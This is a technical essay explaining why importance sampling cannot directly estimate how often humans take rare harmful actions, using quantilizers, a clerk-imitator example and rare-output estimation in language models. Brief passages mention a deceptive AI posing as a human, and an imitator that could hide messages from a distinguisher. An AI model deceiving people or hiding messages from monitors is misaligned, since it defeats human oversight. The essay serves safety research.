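# Why importance sampling cannot evaluate human action densities directly

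## What is importance sampling, and why apply it to human actions?

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating an average under one probability distribution by drawing samples from another. Its classic use is for rare events. If an event happens once in a million trials, almost all the trials in an ordinary simulation will not include it. With importance sampling, the statistician changes the odds so that the event turns up often, then corrects for the change by weighting each sample by its probability under the original distribution (the target) divided by its probability under the altered one (the proposal). Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, says that the method can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

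The target distribution usually comes from a model someone wrote down, such as a model of a queue or a reactor, and anyone with the model can compute its probabilities. Research on AI safety has raised a less usual target, the distribution of human actions. Some safety schemes keep an AI system close to human behaviour, and their guarantees depend on how rarely people take harmful actions. Estimating this is a rare-event problem, so importance sampling looks like the obvious tool. Among these schemes, the quantilizer shows the problem most clearly.

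### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a substitute for agents that maximise expected utility. A maximiser takes whichever action scores best under the utility function its designers wrote, and designers leave things out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximiser set to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that each action would ordinarily be taken. It ranks the actions by utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, measured by base probability, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

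If ten actions are equally likely under the base distribution and q is 0.2, a quantilizer chooses only between the best two, each with probability 0.5. Each had probability 0.1 under the base distribution, so each becomes five times as likely, which is a factor of 1/q. No quantilizer can raise an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

The proof is short, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets it out formally. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Go down the ranking from the best action, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. Each action that fits wholly inside the total gets D(a)/q. One action may straddle the line. If the actions above it add up to T, it gets what remains, 1 − T/q, which equals (q − T)/q. Since T + D(a) is at least q, that remainder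 is at most D(a)/q. Everything further down gets zero. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

and, adding up over any set A of actions,

Q(A) ≤ D(A)/q.

A maximiser has no such limit, because it puts probability 1 on the top-ranked action even if the base gave that action one chance in a billion. A quantilizer's limit also bounds its expected cost. MIRI reports that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of its base.

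### Why the base is human, and why a model stands in for the humans

The ceiling is useful only if bad actions are already rare under the base distribution. If the base takes a disastrous action one time in ten, a limit of a hundred times that rate rules nothing out. Human behaviour is the natural candidate for the base. MIRI suggests a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, and expects the result to behave like a compromise between a human and a maximiser. For example, people generally do not reduce cancer by spreading another fatal illness. The main attraction is that people also avoid many bad actions nobody has thought to list, so the designer does not have to write the list.

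A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is hard to run because it needs about a hundred candidate actions for every decision, and no firm will ask a hundred employees about each one. The online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that nobody knows how to write down a trustworthy base distribution explicitly, and proposes training a generative model on human actions, drawing many samples from it, and returning the best. This method still limits how likely any action can become. An action can be returned only if it is among the n samples, so its probability of being returned is at most n times its probability under the model.

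Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. He ranked recorded human demonstrations by a deliberately flawed reward and trained networks to copy the highest-ranked ones (behavioural cloning). The resulting quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot. One reason he gives for why the theory might fail in practice is that his quantilizers had trajectories sampled from the base distribution but not the distribution itself.

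The trained copy, here called the imitator, has a distribution m over actions. The human action distribution, h, gives the probabilities with which people in that situation take each action. When the imitator serves as the base, the ceiling on the probability of choosing an action in a set A is m(A)/q, not h(A)/q. An imitator can match people closely on common actions and still be wrong by a large factor on rare ones, because rare actions make up so little of its training data. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar concern that sampling further into the unlikely part of the model increases the chance of drawing something that is not human at all, such as a deceptive AI playing the part of a gifted biologist.

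### A clerk and an unverified account

For example, suppose a clerk at a company answers emailed payment requests. Let A be the set of replies that approve a payment to an unverified account. The clerk sends such a reply once in a million requests, so h(A) = 10⁻⁶. The company trains an imitator on the clerk's old correspondence, and the imitator sends such a reply once in ten thousand requests, so m(A) = 10⁻⁴. The company then builds a quantilizer with q = 0.01 on top of the imitator.

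The bound on the probability of A is m(A)/q = 10⁻². With the clerk as the base, it would have been h(A)/q = 10⁻⁴. Over 10,000 requests, the company must allow for up to 100 bad approvals in expectation, compared with up to one if the clerk were the base. The quantilizer can reach the higher bound. If the utility function favours replies that close a request quickly, approvals may well rank near the top, and if all of A falls within the best 1 percent, the quantilizer approves unverified accounts in exactly 1 percent of cases.

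Ordinary testing would hardly reveal the fault. If the imitator agrees with the clerk on the relative frequency of all other replies, its average log-loss, the usual measure of fit in training, is worse than a perfect copy's by less than 0.0001 per reply. To see the fault, the company must compare m(A) with h(A). On average, the clerk approves an unverified account once in a million replies. Estimating h(A) by counting, with a standard error of 10 percent, would require about a hundred such approvals, and therefore about a hundred million replies.

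### How the weights work

Let p be any target distribution and g any proposal, and let 1_A(x) be 1 when x is in A and 0 otherwise. The probability of A under the target is

p(A) = Σ p(x) 1_A(x) = Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · 1_A(x).

All that happened between the two sums is a multiplication and division by g(x). But the sum on the right is an average under g. So one can draw x₁, …, xₙ from g, give each the weight w(x) = p(x)/g(x), and average the weights of the draws that land in A, counting the others as zero:

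estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1_A(xᵢ).

Each term has expectation p(A), so their average does too, for any n, which means the estimator is unbiased. This requires g to give some probability to every action in A that the target can produce. If g never draws an action, the estimate omits it with no sign that it is missing.

Unbiasedness says nothing about how far a single run may stray. A direct draw from the target has variance p(A) − p(A)², while a weighted draw has variance

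Σ p(x)²/g(x) − p(A)², summed over the actions in A.

A weighted draw is less noisy than a direct draw from the target when the weights on A, averaged in proportion to p, are below 1. This means the proposal has to make the actions in A more likely than the target does, and in roughly the right proportions. The best proposal is the target restricted to A and scaled up to sum to one. Every weight then equals p(A), and the variance is zero. The lecture slides *Monte Carlo Integration II* prove the general form of this result. Writing down that proposal requires already knowing p(A), so the result is more useful as a guide to designing proposals than as a recipe.

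Sometimes the target is known only up to a constant. One can compute a function f(x) proportional to p(x), but not the total that would turn it into probabilities. The self-normalised version of the estimator handles this case. With weights v(x) = f(x)/g(x),

estimate = Σ v(xᵢ) 1_A(xᵢ) / Σ v(xᵢ),

and the unknown constant cancels between top and bottom. There is a price. The estimate is slightly biased for finite n, though the bias vanishes as n grows. The proposal must now cover everything the target can produce, in A or out of it, because the denominator depends on all of it. For a rare event the ideal proposal spends half its draws outside A, and even then the relative error cannot fall below about 2/√n. The estimator also still needs f, which is to say the relative probability of any two actions it samples.

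### The clerk's replies by hand

Suppose, unrealistically, that we know the clerk's exact probabilities and that the clerk has only four possible replies. The proposal distribution below makes the two approvals common.

| Reply | Target h(x) | Proposal g(x) | Weight h(x)/g(x) | In A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bank letter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | no |
| Refuse | 0.399999 | 0.3 | 1.33333 | no |
| Approve, with a note | 0.0000008 | 0.2 | 0.000004 | yes |
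| Approve, no comment | 0.0000002 | 0.2 | 0.000001 | yes |

The expected value of a weighted draw is 0.2 × 0.000004 + 0.2 × 0.000001 = 0.000001, which is h(A). Suppose ten replies drawn from the proposal are four requests for a bank letter, two refusals, three approvals with a note and one approval without. The weights in A add up to 0.000013, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The self-normalised version divides by the sum of all ten weights, about 10.67, and gives 1.22 × 10⁻⁶. Both estimates are within a third of the true value. By the variance formula, 240 draws reduce the standard error to 10 percent of h(A), while counting the clerk's own replies took a hundred million to reach the same precision.

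A bad proposal can make importance sampling worse than direct counting. Suppose g gives the approval without comment a probability of 0.4 but the approval with a note only 10⁻⁹. Almost every run will miss the approval with a note, so the estimates will settle near 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true value, and nothing in the output will suggest an error. The estimator is still unbiased, because the missing reply appears about once in a billion draws with a weight of 800. But its variance is about 640 times that of direct counting.

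### Where the target can be computed

Importance sampling for rare behaviour in language models begins with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight input distributions, they ran the model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and treated the resulting frequencies as the true probabilities. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method roughly 2¹⁶ model calls (about 65,000). With that many calls, plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

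Wu and Hilton's experiment depends on formally specified input distributions. Each position in the input draws its token independently from a known list with known frequencies. One distribution uses hexadecimal characters, and another uses English words weighted by how often they occur in English text. The probability of an entire input is then a product of a few dozen known numbers, so p(x) can be computed exactly for any x. The English distribution keeps only the word frequencies of human writing and ignores word order, so its samples are incoherent. Wu and Hilton name the independence of the tokens as a main limitation of their set-up.

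Wu and Hilton compared four methods, two of which use importance sampling with different proposals. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and raises the probability of tokens that, on average, push the model towards the target output. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, with a step adapted from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Because it takes the whole input into account, it can exploit combinations of tokens. The other two methods don't search for inputs that trigger the target output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² synthetic ones. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the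 target token's score and the highest score, and uses the curve's tail to estimate the probability of the target output.

For a true probability p and an estimate r, Wu and Hilton scored each method by the loss p/r − ln(p/r) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. Overestimating by a factor of ten gives a loss of 1.4, and underestimating by the same factor gives 6.7. The table shows each method's average loss over the eight distributions. The constant guess represents what plain sampling achieves.

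| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, and MHIS gained the advantage over ITGIS as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to interactions between tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. Losses varied a good deal around the averages (on the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another), and none of them was small. A method that always guessed about four times too low, or eleven times too high, would have a loss of 1.48.

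There is also some doubt about the scoring. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's outputs through a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They reran ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero, and found that the importance sampling estimates frequently collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found no triggering input. The reference values for such tokens are also imprecise. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, did better than all three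 under a roughly symmetric loss on two of the models and tied with QLD on the other.

Later work sampled random outputs instead of random inputs, with the language model itself as the target. A language model computes a probability for each token it produces, so the probability of a complete response is again a product of known numbers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often safety-trained models give a harmful answer to a fixed query. They used an altered copy of the same model, which gives such answers more readily, as the proposal and reweighted its responses back to the original. The results matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same identity to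 a model's completions. Direct sampling, by comparison, needs around a million responses for an event of probability 10⁻⁵, according to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

The clerk's imitator is a model of this kind, and its m(A) of 10⁻⁴ lies within the range that Angell and colleagues measured. The company could try to use it to estimate h(A), with the imitator as the proposal and the clerk as the target. If the imitator is exactly a hundred times more likely than the clerk to write each approving reply, a million draws from it would estimate h(A) about as precisely as a hundred million of the clerk's own replies. Wu and Hilton note that any technique for finding bad inputs can be turned into such an estimator if the ratios can be computed. Here the ratio for each approving reply x is h(x)/m(x). The network supplies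 m(x), but h(x) is the probability that the clerk would have written exactly that reply.

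## What is missing when the target distribution is a person?

The company cannot look up h(x). It can watch the clerk answer emails, and it can show a draft to the clerk or a colleague and ask what they think of it. Neither gives the probability that the clerk would have written that draft, which importance sampling requires.

### Four kinds of access

Sampling access returns an action x drawn at random with probability h(x). Evaluation access returns the number h(x) for a chosen action x. Comparison takes two chosen actions, x and y, and returns the ratio h(x)/h(y), or at least a random pick between them in that proportion. Judgement takes one chosen action and returns a verdict on it, such as whether the reply approves an unverified account.

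| Access | The clerk | A language model | A traffic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, one reply per email | Yes, as many as wanted | Yes, as many as wanted |
| Evaluation | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Comparison | Not directly | Yes, by dividing two evaluations | Usually no |
| Judgement | Yes | Yes, when prompted for one | Only what its rules test, such as a collision |

The clerk and the simulator both lack evaluation access. Diggle and Gratton (1984) distinguished prescribed models, which state the distribution of the data as a formula with parameters, from implicit models, which, like the simulator, specify a random mechanism that generates the data. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) lists climate, population genetics and ecology as fields where implicit models are natural, because scientists understand the mechanism well enough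 to simulate it. An implicit model has a density, but computing it means adding up the probabilities of all the paths through the mechanism that end in the same output, and there are usually far too many. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) points out that a model can be both prescribed and implicit, and ordinary language models are an example.

Diggle and Gratton handled implicit models by running the simulation many times and smoothing the outputs into an estimated density. This is harder with a person. A simulator can restart from the same state each time, but a clerk who gets the same email twice remembers the first one. There is also no available program that reproduces the clerk's behaviour. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour cloning with continuous actions among the problems where the density of the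 demonstrated behaviour is implicit.

### How much evaluation access saves

In *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014) worked out how many queries various tasks need when an algorithm can both sample a distribution and evaluate it, and compared the results with known bounds for sampling alone. The table gives the bounds for a distribution over n outcomes, leaving out constant factors. Here ε is the error allowed as a proportion, and Δ is the error allowed in the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are.

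| Task | Samples alone | Samples and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether all outcomes are equally likely | √n/ε² | 1/ε |
| Estimate the entropy | n/log n | At most log²(n/Δ)/Δ², at least log n |
| Estimate how many outcomes can occur | n/log n | 1/ε² |

Most of the reduction in samples from evaluation access comes from drawing outcomes, looking up their probabilities, applying a function to each probability and averaging the results. Entropy is the average of the negative log probability. A 50-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10²³⁵ possible values. Estimating the entropy of an arbitrary distribution over them would take something like 10²³² samples without evaluation access, but a few hundred thousand queries with it. Several of Canonne and Rubinfeld's algorithms also work when the reported probabilities are off by a small factor.

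These are worst-case figures, and clerks do not write arbitrary strings. Canonne and Rubinfeld note that far fewer samples suffice if the distribution has a particular shape, for example if it is smooth in a specified way, but someone has to know that shape. They also mention Google's published statistics on five-word sequences, which came with the underlying texts and so allowed both sampling and evaluation. However, the probabilities one can evaluate there come from Google's model of English, not from the people who wrote the texts.

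Being able to compare the probabilities of two replies would be nearly as useful as evaluating each one directly. In earlier work that Canonne and Rubinfeld cite, an algorithm can choose a set of outcomes and draw from the distribution restricted to that set. Testing whether all outcomes are equally likely then takes about 1/ε² draws, however large n is. If the set contains only two replies, we can estimate their relative probability from repeated draws. But a clerk shown two drafts may not choose between them in proportion to how often the clerk would have written each one.

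### The weight, term by term

In the company's scheme, the imitator supplies both the reply x and g(x), and a colleague can decide whether x belongs to A. The missing quantity is h(x), the probability that the clerk would write exactly those words. If each character carries about one bit of information, an ordinary 200-character reply has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰, or 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Most of the clerk's emails, even routine ones, will never recur word for word.

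The company might try to avoid such tiny numbers by treating all approvals of unverified accounts as a single action. That action's weight is h(A)/g(A), but h(A) is what the company set out to estimate.

A different kind of judge could in principle supply the ratio h(x)/m(x). Suppose the judge sees replies drawn equally from the clerk and the imitator and gives the probability D that each came from the clerk. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan show that D/(1 − D) equals h(x)/m(x) if those probabilities are exactly right. For the bad approvals, the correct odds would be 1 to 100. A colleague who only finds a reply odd or out of character has not given those odds.

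The self-normalised estimator doesn't need the target's normalising constant. This helps in physics, where the energy of each state often gives its relative probability but the total over all states can't be computed. Wu and Hilton used a similar shortcut in MHIS. Their proposal is the input's original probability times an exponential of the target token's score, divided by a constant they never computed, because the random walk needs only ratios, in which the constant cancels. The company can't use this shortcut for the clerk because it has no formula even for the ratio h(x)/h(y).

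Using the clerk's replies as the draws and the imitator as the target would still require the unknown h, because the weight becomes m(x)/h(x). Even a successful estimate would only give m(A), which the company can already measure by running the imitator.

### What log loss measures and what it leaves out

The company can still use the clerk's records to compute the imitator's log loss, also called the cross-entropy. The network can evaluate m(x) at each recorded reply x, and the log loss is the average of −ln m(x) over those replies. The company cannot do the reverse and evaluate h at replies the imitator wrote, which limits the comparisons it can make between the clerk and the imitator.

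The KL divergence from the clerk to the imitator is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken over the clerk's replies:

KL(h‖m) = Σ h(x) ln[h(x)/m(x)] = (log loss of m) − H(h),

where H(h) = −Σ h(x) ln h(x) is the clerk's entropy. The log loss is measurable, but H(h) is an average of ln h(x), so it needs the missing density. The divergence in the other direction, KL(m‖h), averages over the imitator's replies and needs ln h(x) there. If the imitator ever writes something that the clerk never would, it is infinite.

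| Quantity | Draws come from | Densities needed | Can the company estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss of m | Clerk | m | Yes |
| H(h) | Clerk | h | Only from above |
| KL(h‖m) | Clerk | h and m | Only from above |
| KL(m‖h) | Imitator | h and m | No |
| KL(h‖m₁) − KL(h‖m₂) | Clerk | m₁ and m₂ | Yes |

The last row is why log loss is so useful in training. When the company compares two imitators, m₁ and m₂, the clerk's entropy appears in both divergences and cancels, so the company can learn which imitator is closer to the clerk without learning how close either one is. Amalanshu and colleagues call the differences between such divergences expected log density ratios, and they prove limits on how precisely these can be estimated. If both imitators are 20 nats from the clerk (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), then with 1,000 replies any confidence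 interval guaranteed for every possible clerk will nearly always be at least 26 nats wide. Ordinary error bars on log loss are much narrower because they assume that the sample hasn't missed a rare reply with an enormous loss.

The entropy is hard to estimate even for English as a whole. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four language models predicted real text as the amount of preceding text increased. A model's log loss on the text is an upper bound on the text's entropy. On a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly over the long range, which is reassuring about the models but doesn't establish how far the true entropy lies below their losses. Scheibner and colleagues consider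 the data compatible with a conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero.

More data from the clerk would help less than one might expect. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit on lower bounds on entropy that are calculated from how often outcomes repeat in N samples. If such a bound is valid for every distribution, it will almost never exceed ln(2kN²), where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. With a million replies and k = 100, this limit is about 33 nats. A clerk whose replies carry 200 bits has an entropy of about 139 nats. Even for a perfect copy of the clerk, whose log loss would be 139 nats, subtracting the best such bound would show only that the copy's divergence from the clerk is at most about 106 nats. The faulty imitator's divergence from the clerk is less than 0.0001 nats.

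McAllester and Stratos prove a similar result for KL(m‖h) when m is known completely and h only through N samples. No lower bound that holds for every h can reliably exceed ln N, which is 13.8 nats for a million replies. If the clerk secretly passes one email in a million to the imitator, every reply has at least a millionth of the probability under h that it has under m, so KL(m‖h) is at most ln 1,000,000. Yet there is more than a one-in-three chance that a million recorded replies include none written by the imitator, and the records then look exactly like those of a clerk who never passed any emails on. The records can't provide an upper bound either. If the imitator sometimes writes a reply that isn't in the records, we can't tell from them whether the clerk would write it once in a billion emails or never, and if the answer is never, the divergence is infinite.

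These theorems are about guarantees that hold for any clerk. They may not apply if we make assumptions about the clerk, and McAllester and Stratos recommend estimators without such guarantees for practical use.

### Retrodiction

Importance sampling does have a legitimate use on human answers, but it estimates the imitator's density. Some imitators choose a hidden variable z, such as an intention or a plan, before producing an answer. The probability of the answer is then a sum over everything that z might have been:

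m(x) = Σ m(z) m(x|z).

If the sum is too long to compute, we can draw z from a proposal r and average the weights m(z) m(x|z)/r(z). We can compute every factor in these weights because the imitator is a program.

Suppose an imitator is cautious with probability 0.9 and hurried with probability 0.1. It gives the clerk's actual reply with probability 0.001 when cautious and 0.2 when hurried. The true m(x) is 0.0009 + 0.02 = 0.0209. A proposal that picks "hurried" with probability 0.9 produces weights of about 0.0222 for hurried draws and 0.009 for cautious ones, which average to 0.0209 over the proposal's draws. A language model that writes out its reasoning before replying has the same structure, with the reasoning as z. Many chains of thought can lead to the same reply.

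Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* calls this way of training retrodiction. The imitator is scored by the estimated log probability it gave the human's actual answer, so it has to be possible to show in hindsight that the answer was likely. Arbital suggests importance sampling as a possible general theory of the method. The main attraction of retrodiction is safety. An imitator trained instead to fool a distinguisher, which tries to tell its answers from human ones, could hide messages in its output that the distinguisher can't detect.

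Arbital also lists the drawback that it is hard to tell when the imitator is doing badly in absolute terms. If people always solve a Sudoku and the imitator can't, a distinguisher can catch it by checking the solution. A retrodiction score has no such reference point, because the best achievable score depends on the human entropy.

### Simulated drivers

Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, uses the same method to test whether simulated road users behave like real ones. In its public challenge, each entrant's model receives about a second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, explain that they have examples of human driving but no formula for its distribution, so they score the recorded driving under the model's distribution. Entrants submit only samples, so the model's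 densities are missing as well. Waymo therefore fits histograms to the 32 versions for nine measurements, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, and uses them to estimate how likely the recorded values were. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes the same basic procedure.

The best entrant in 2023 scored 0.645, a model that kept everyone at constant speed scored 0.287, and replaying the recording itself scored 0.722. The replay falls short of 1 because the scoring pools moments across the eight seconds. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as a practical ceiling, since the replay has seen the answer. The score a perfect model of human drivers would get is unknown, because it depends on how much drivers vary in an identical scene and Waymo has only one recorded future for each. (Later scores are not comparable,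 as Waymo revises the metrics every year, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).)

A model can also score well for the wrong behavior. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise made a human-driven car appear to cross the edge of the road, so models that hit the boundary more often could score better. The samples from h were faulty, and the score included no independent check on whether a person would have driven there.

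### Units and coding

Unlike the clerk's four replies, a driver's speed is continuous, so the probability of any exact value is zero and we evaluate a density instead, meaning probability per unit. Its value therefore depends on the unit. Suppose the human density at 10 metres per second is 0.18 per metre per second. The same speed is 36 kilometres per hour, where the density is 0.18/3.6 = 0.05 per kilometre per hour. In general, if y is a recoding of x, the density at y is the density at x multiplied by |dx/dy|.

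A weight doesn't depend on the units, because the conversion factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the proposal's density at that speed is 0.36 when speed is measured in metres per second, it is 0.10 in kilometres per hour, but the weight is 0.5 in both. KL divergence doesn't change either, because it is an average of log ratios. Log loss does change, by ln 3.6 or about 1.28 nats, so a log loss for continuous actions means little without its units. Entropy changes by the same amount. For speeds spread evenly over a range of half a metre per second, it is −0.69 nats in metres per second and +0.59 nats in kilometres per hour.

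Text has a similar issue. Language models split text into tokens differently, so Scheibner and colleagues converted losses per token to losses per character before comparing models. One of the models averaged 4.79 characters per token on the web pages. An action's probability also depends on whether two replies that differ only in a comma count as one action or two, since merging them adds their probabilities.

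A substitute for h(x) must therefore use the same units and the same list of actions as the proposal. Dividing a human density per m/s by a proposal density per km/h multiplies every weight, and therefore the estimate of h(A), by 3.6. The self-normalised estimator cancels this error because the factor is constant, but it does not cancel the error from defining one density over speed and the other over the logarithm of speed, where the conversion factor varies between actions.

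## Can observed human actions replace the missing density?

The clerk's past replies are the company's only source of information about h that doesn't involve a model. The company could count the bad approvals among them instead of using importance sampling, or it could try to estimate the missing h(x) from them.

### Counting

Suppose the company checks N replies and finds no approval of an unverified account. If the clerk's true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np), which drops to 5 percent when Np reaches 3. A rate above 3/N would therefore produce at least one bad approval at least 95 percent of the time, so 3/N is an upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication in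 some procedure. They credit it to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30.

A record of 30,000 clean replies puts an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on the clerk's rate. The imitator's rate is also 10⁻⁴, so the company can't rule out that the clerk is no safer than the imitator. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million clean replies, which the clerk would need 120 years to write at 100 replies a day and 250 working days a year.

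Even then, the record would probably include at least one bad approval. At the clerk's true rate of 10⁻⁶, we should expect three in 3 million replies, and the chance of none is only 5 percent. If there are exactly three, the upper limit on the rate is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The rule also assumes the replies are independent. Suppose the clerk makes bad approvals only on bad days, when the clerk approves ten requests out of a hundred without looking. The 30,000 replies cover 300 days, so the company has only 300 independent observations of whether a day is bad, and it can show only that the frequency of bad days is at most 3/300, or 1 percent. The clerk's overall rate of bad approvals could then be as high as 1 percent of 10 percent, or 10⁻³, ten times the limit the rule gives for 30,000 independent replies.

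Using past records also assumes that future requests resemble past ones. Suppose one past request in a thousand was a forged message from the chief executive, and the records contain 30 replies to such messages. If none of those replies approved the request, the records show only that the approval rate for forgeries is below about 10 percent. If forgeries later grow to a tenth of all requests, the upper bound on the overall rate rises to about 1 percent.

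Hiring more clerks would shorten the wait, and 120 of them could answer 3 million requests in a year. But the count of bad approvals would then describe the average clerk, and one reckless clerk could account for most of them.

### An unbiased estimate in place of h(x)

Counting makes no use of the imitator, which can write thousands of bad approvals. Their weights are missing only h(x), and importance sampling can use a random estimate of h(x) instead of the exact value, as long as the estimate is right on average. *Lazy ABC* (Prangle, 2014) sets out the argument for Bayesian statistics, where the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for given parameter values, is hard to compute. If the estimates of the likelihood are unbiased and never negative, the weighted averages still converge to the right answer.

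The clerk's records supply such an estimate. Let y₁, …, y_N be N of the clerk's replies, and let S(x) be the share of them that are identical to x:

S(x) = (1/N) Σ 1[yⱼ = x].

Each reply equals x with probability h(x), so the expected value of S(x) is h(x). The company can now draw x₁, …, xₙ from any proposal g that covers A and compute

estimate = (1/n) Σ [S(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] 1_A(xᵢ).

For a given xᵢ, the average of S(xᵢ) over possible records is h(xᵢ), so the bracket averages to the ordinary weight h(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ). The expected value of the estimate is therefore h(A). This gives the company a valid importance sampling estimate of the clerk's rate without evaluating h.

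Unfortunately, the estimate is never better than the plain count. To see this, hold the clerk's replies fixed and average over everything the proposal might have drawn:

Σ g(x) · [S(x)/g(x)] = Σ S(x), summed over the actions in A.

The proposal's probabilities cancel, and the sum on the right is the share of the clerk's replies that fall in A. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, replacing an estimator with its average given all the data that bear on the unknown quantity never increases its variance. Averaging over the imitator's drafts loses no information about the clerk, because the drafts contain none. The variance of the weighted estimate is the variance of this share plus whatever the random choice of drafts adds.

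Suppose a much worse clerk, choosing among the four replies in the earlier table, approves one request in ten, always with a note. Then S is 0.1 for approval with a note and zero for approval without comment. The proposal gives each approval a probability of 0.2, so every draw of the approval with a note gets a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If three of ten draws are approvals with a note, the estimate is 0.15, and if only one is, it is 0.05. Over many draws the estimate settles at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which the company already knew from counting the clerk's replies.

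The result is worse if the company collects new replies from the clerk for every draft it wants to weigh. Suppose A contains K equally likely actions, so that each has probability h(A)/K, and suppose the proposal is the ideal one, which picks evenly among them. For each draft x, the company takes M new replies and computes S(x) from those alone. The weighted term is K·S(x). Its mean is h(A), and its variance is

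K² · (h(A)/K)(1 − h(A)/K)/M ≈ K·h(A)/M.

With n drafts, the company uses N = nM replies, and the relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the mean) is about K/(N·h(A)). The relative variance of plain counting is about 1/(N·h(A)), as Guyader (2016) notes in his slides *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. The method with drafts therefore needs K times as many replies as plain counting, because the company compares each reply with only one of the K actions and discards a bad approval that is worded differently. If there are a thousand ways to approve an unverified account, a standard error of 10 percent takes a hundred billion replies instead of a hundred million.

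A real email can be worded in far more than a thousand ways, so S(x) will be zero for almost every draft the imitator writes, and the estimate will be zero too.

The company could loosen the test to count replies that are close to x, not just identical to it. Prangle describes a method of this kind, approximate Bayesian computation, which estimates the likelihood as 1 if a simulated dataset's summary statistics fall within some tolerance of the observed ones, and 0 otherwise. This estimate is typically biased, and it gets worse as the number of summary statistics grows. If the company loosens the test so far that all bad approvals match one another, K becomes 1 and the method reduces to counting.

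### Why the same idea works elsewhere

Statisticians routinely use random weights, but they have something the company lacks. Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, studied these weights in Markov chain Monte Carlo, where a random walk visits each point in proportion to its probability. The algorithm accepts or rejects each move by comparing the densities at the new and current points. Andrieu and Roberts, building on Beaumont's work, replaced both densities with unbiased estimates and proved that the walk still converges to the exact target if the algorithm keeps the estimate for the current point until the walk moves. If the algorithm draws a new estimate for the current point at every step, the walk generally converges only to an approximation.

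Their estimates work like the retrodiction estimate of an imitator's m(x), by sampling hidden variables and averaging weights computed from a known joint density. Such an estimate is unbiased and can be quite precise because the weights come from a formula. There is no formula for the clerk at any level, so we can only match raw replies.

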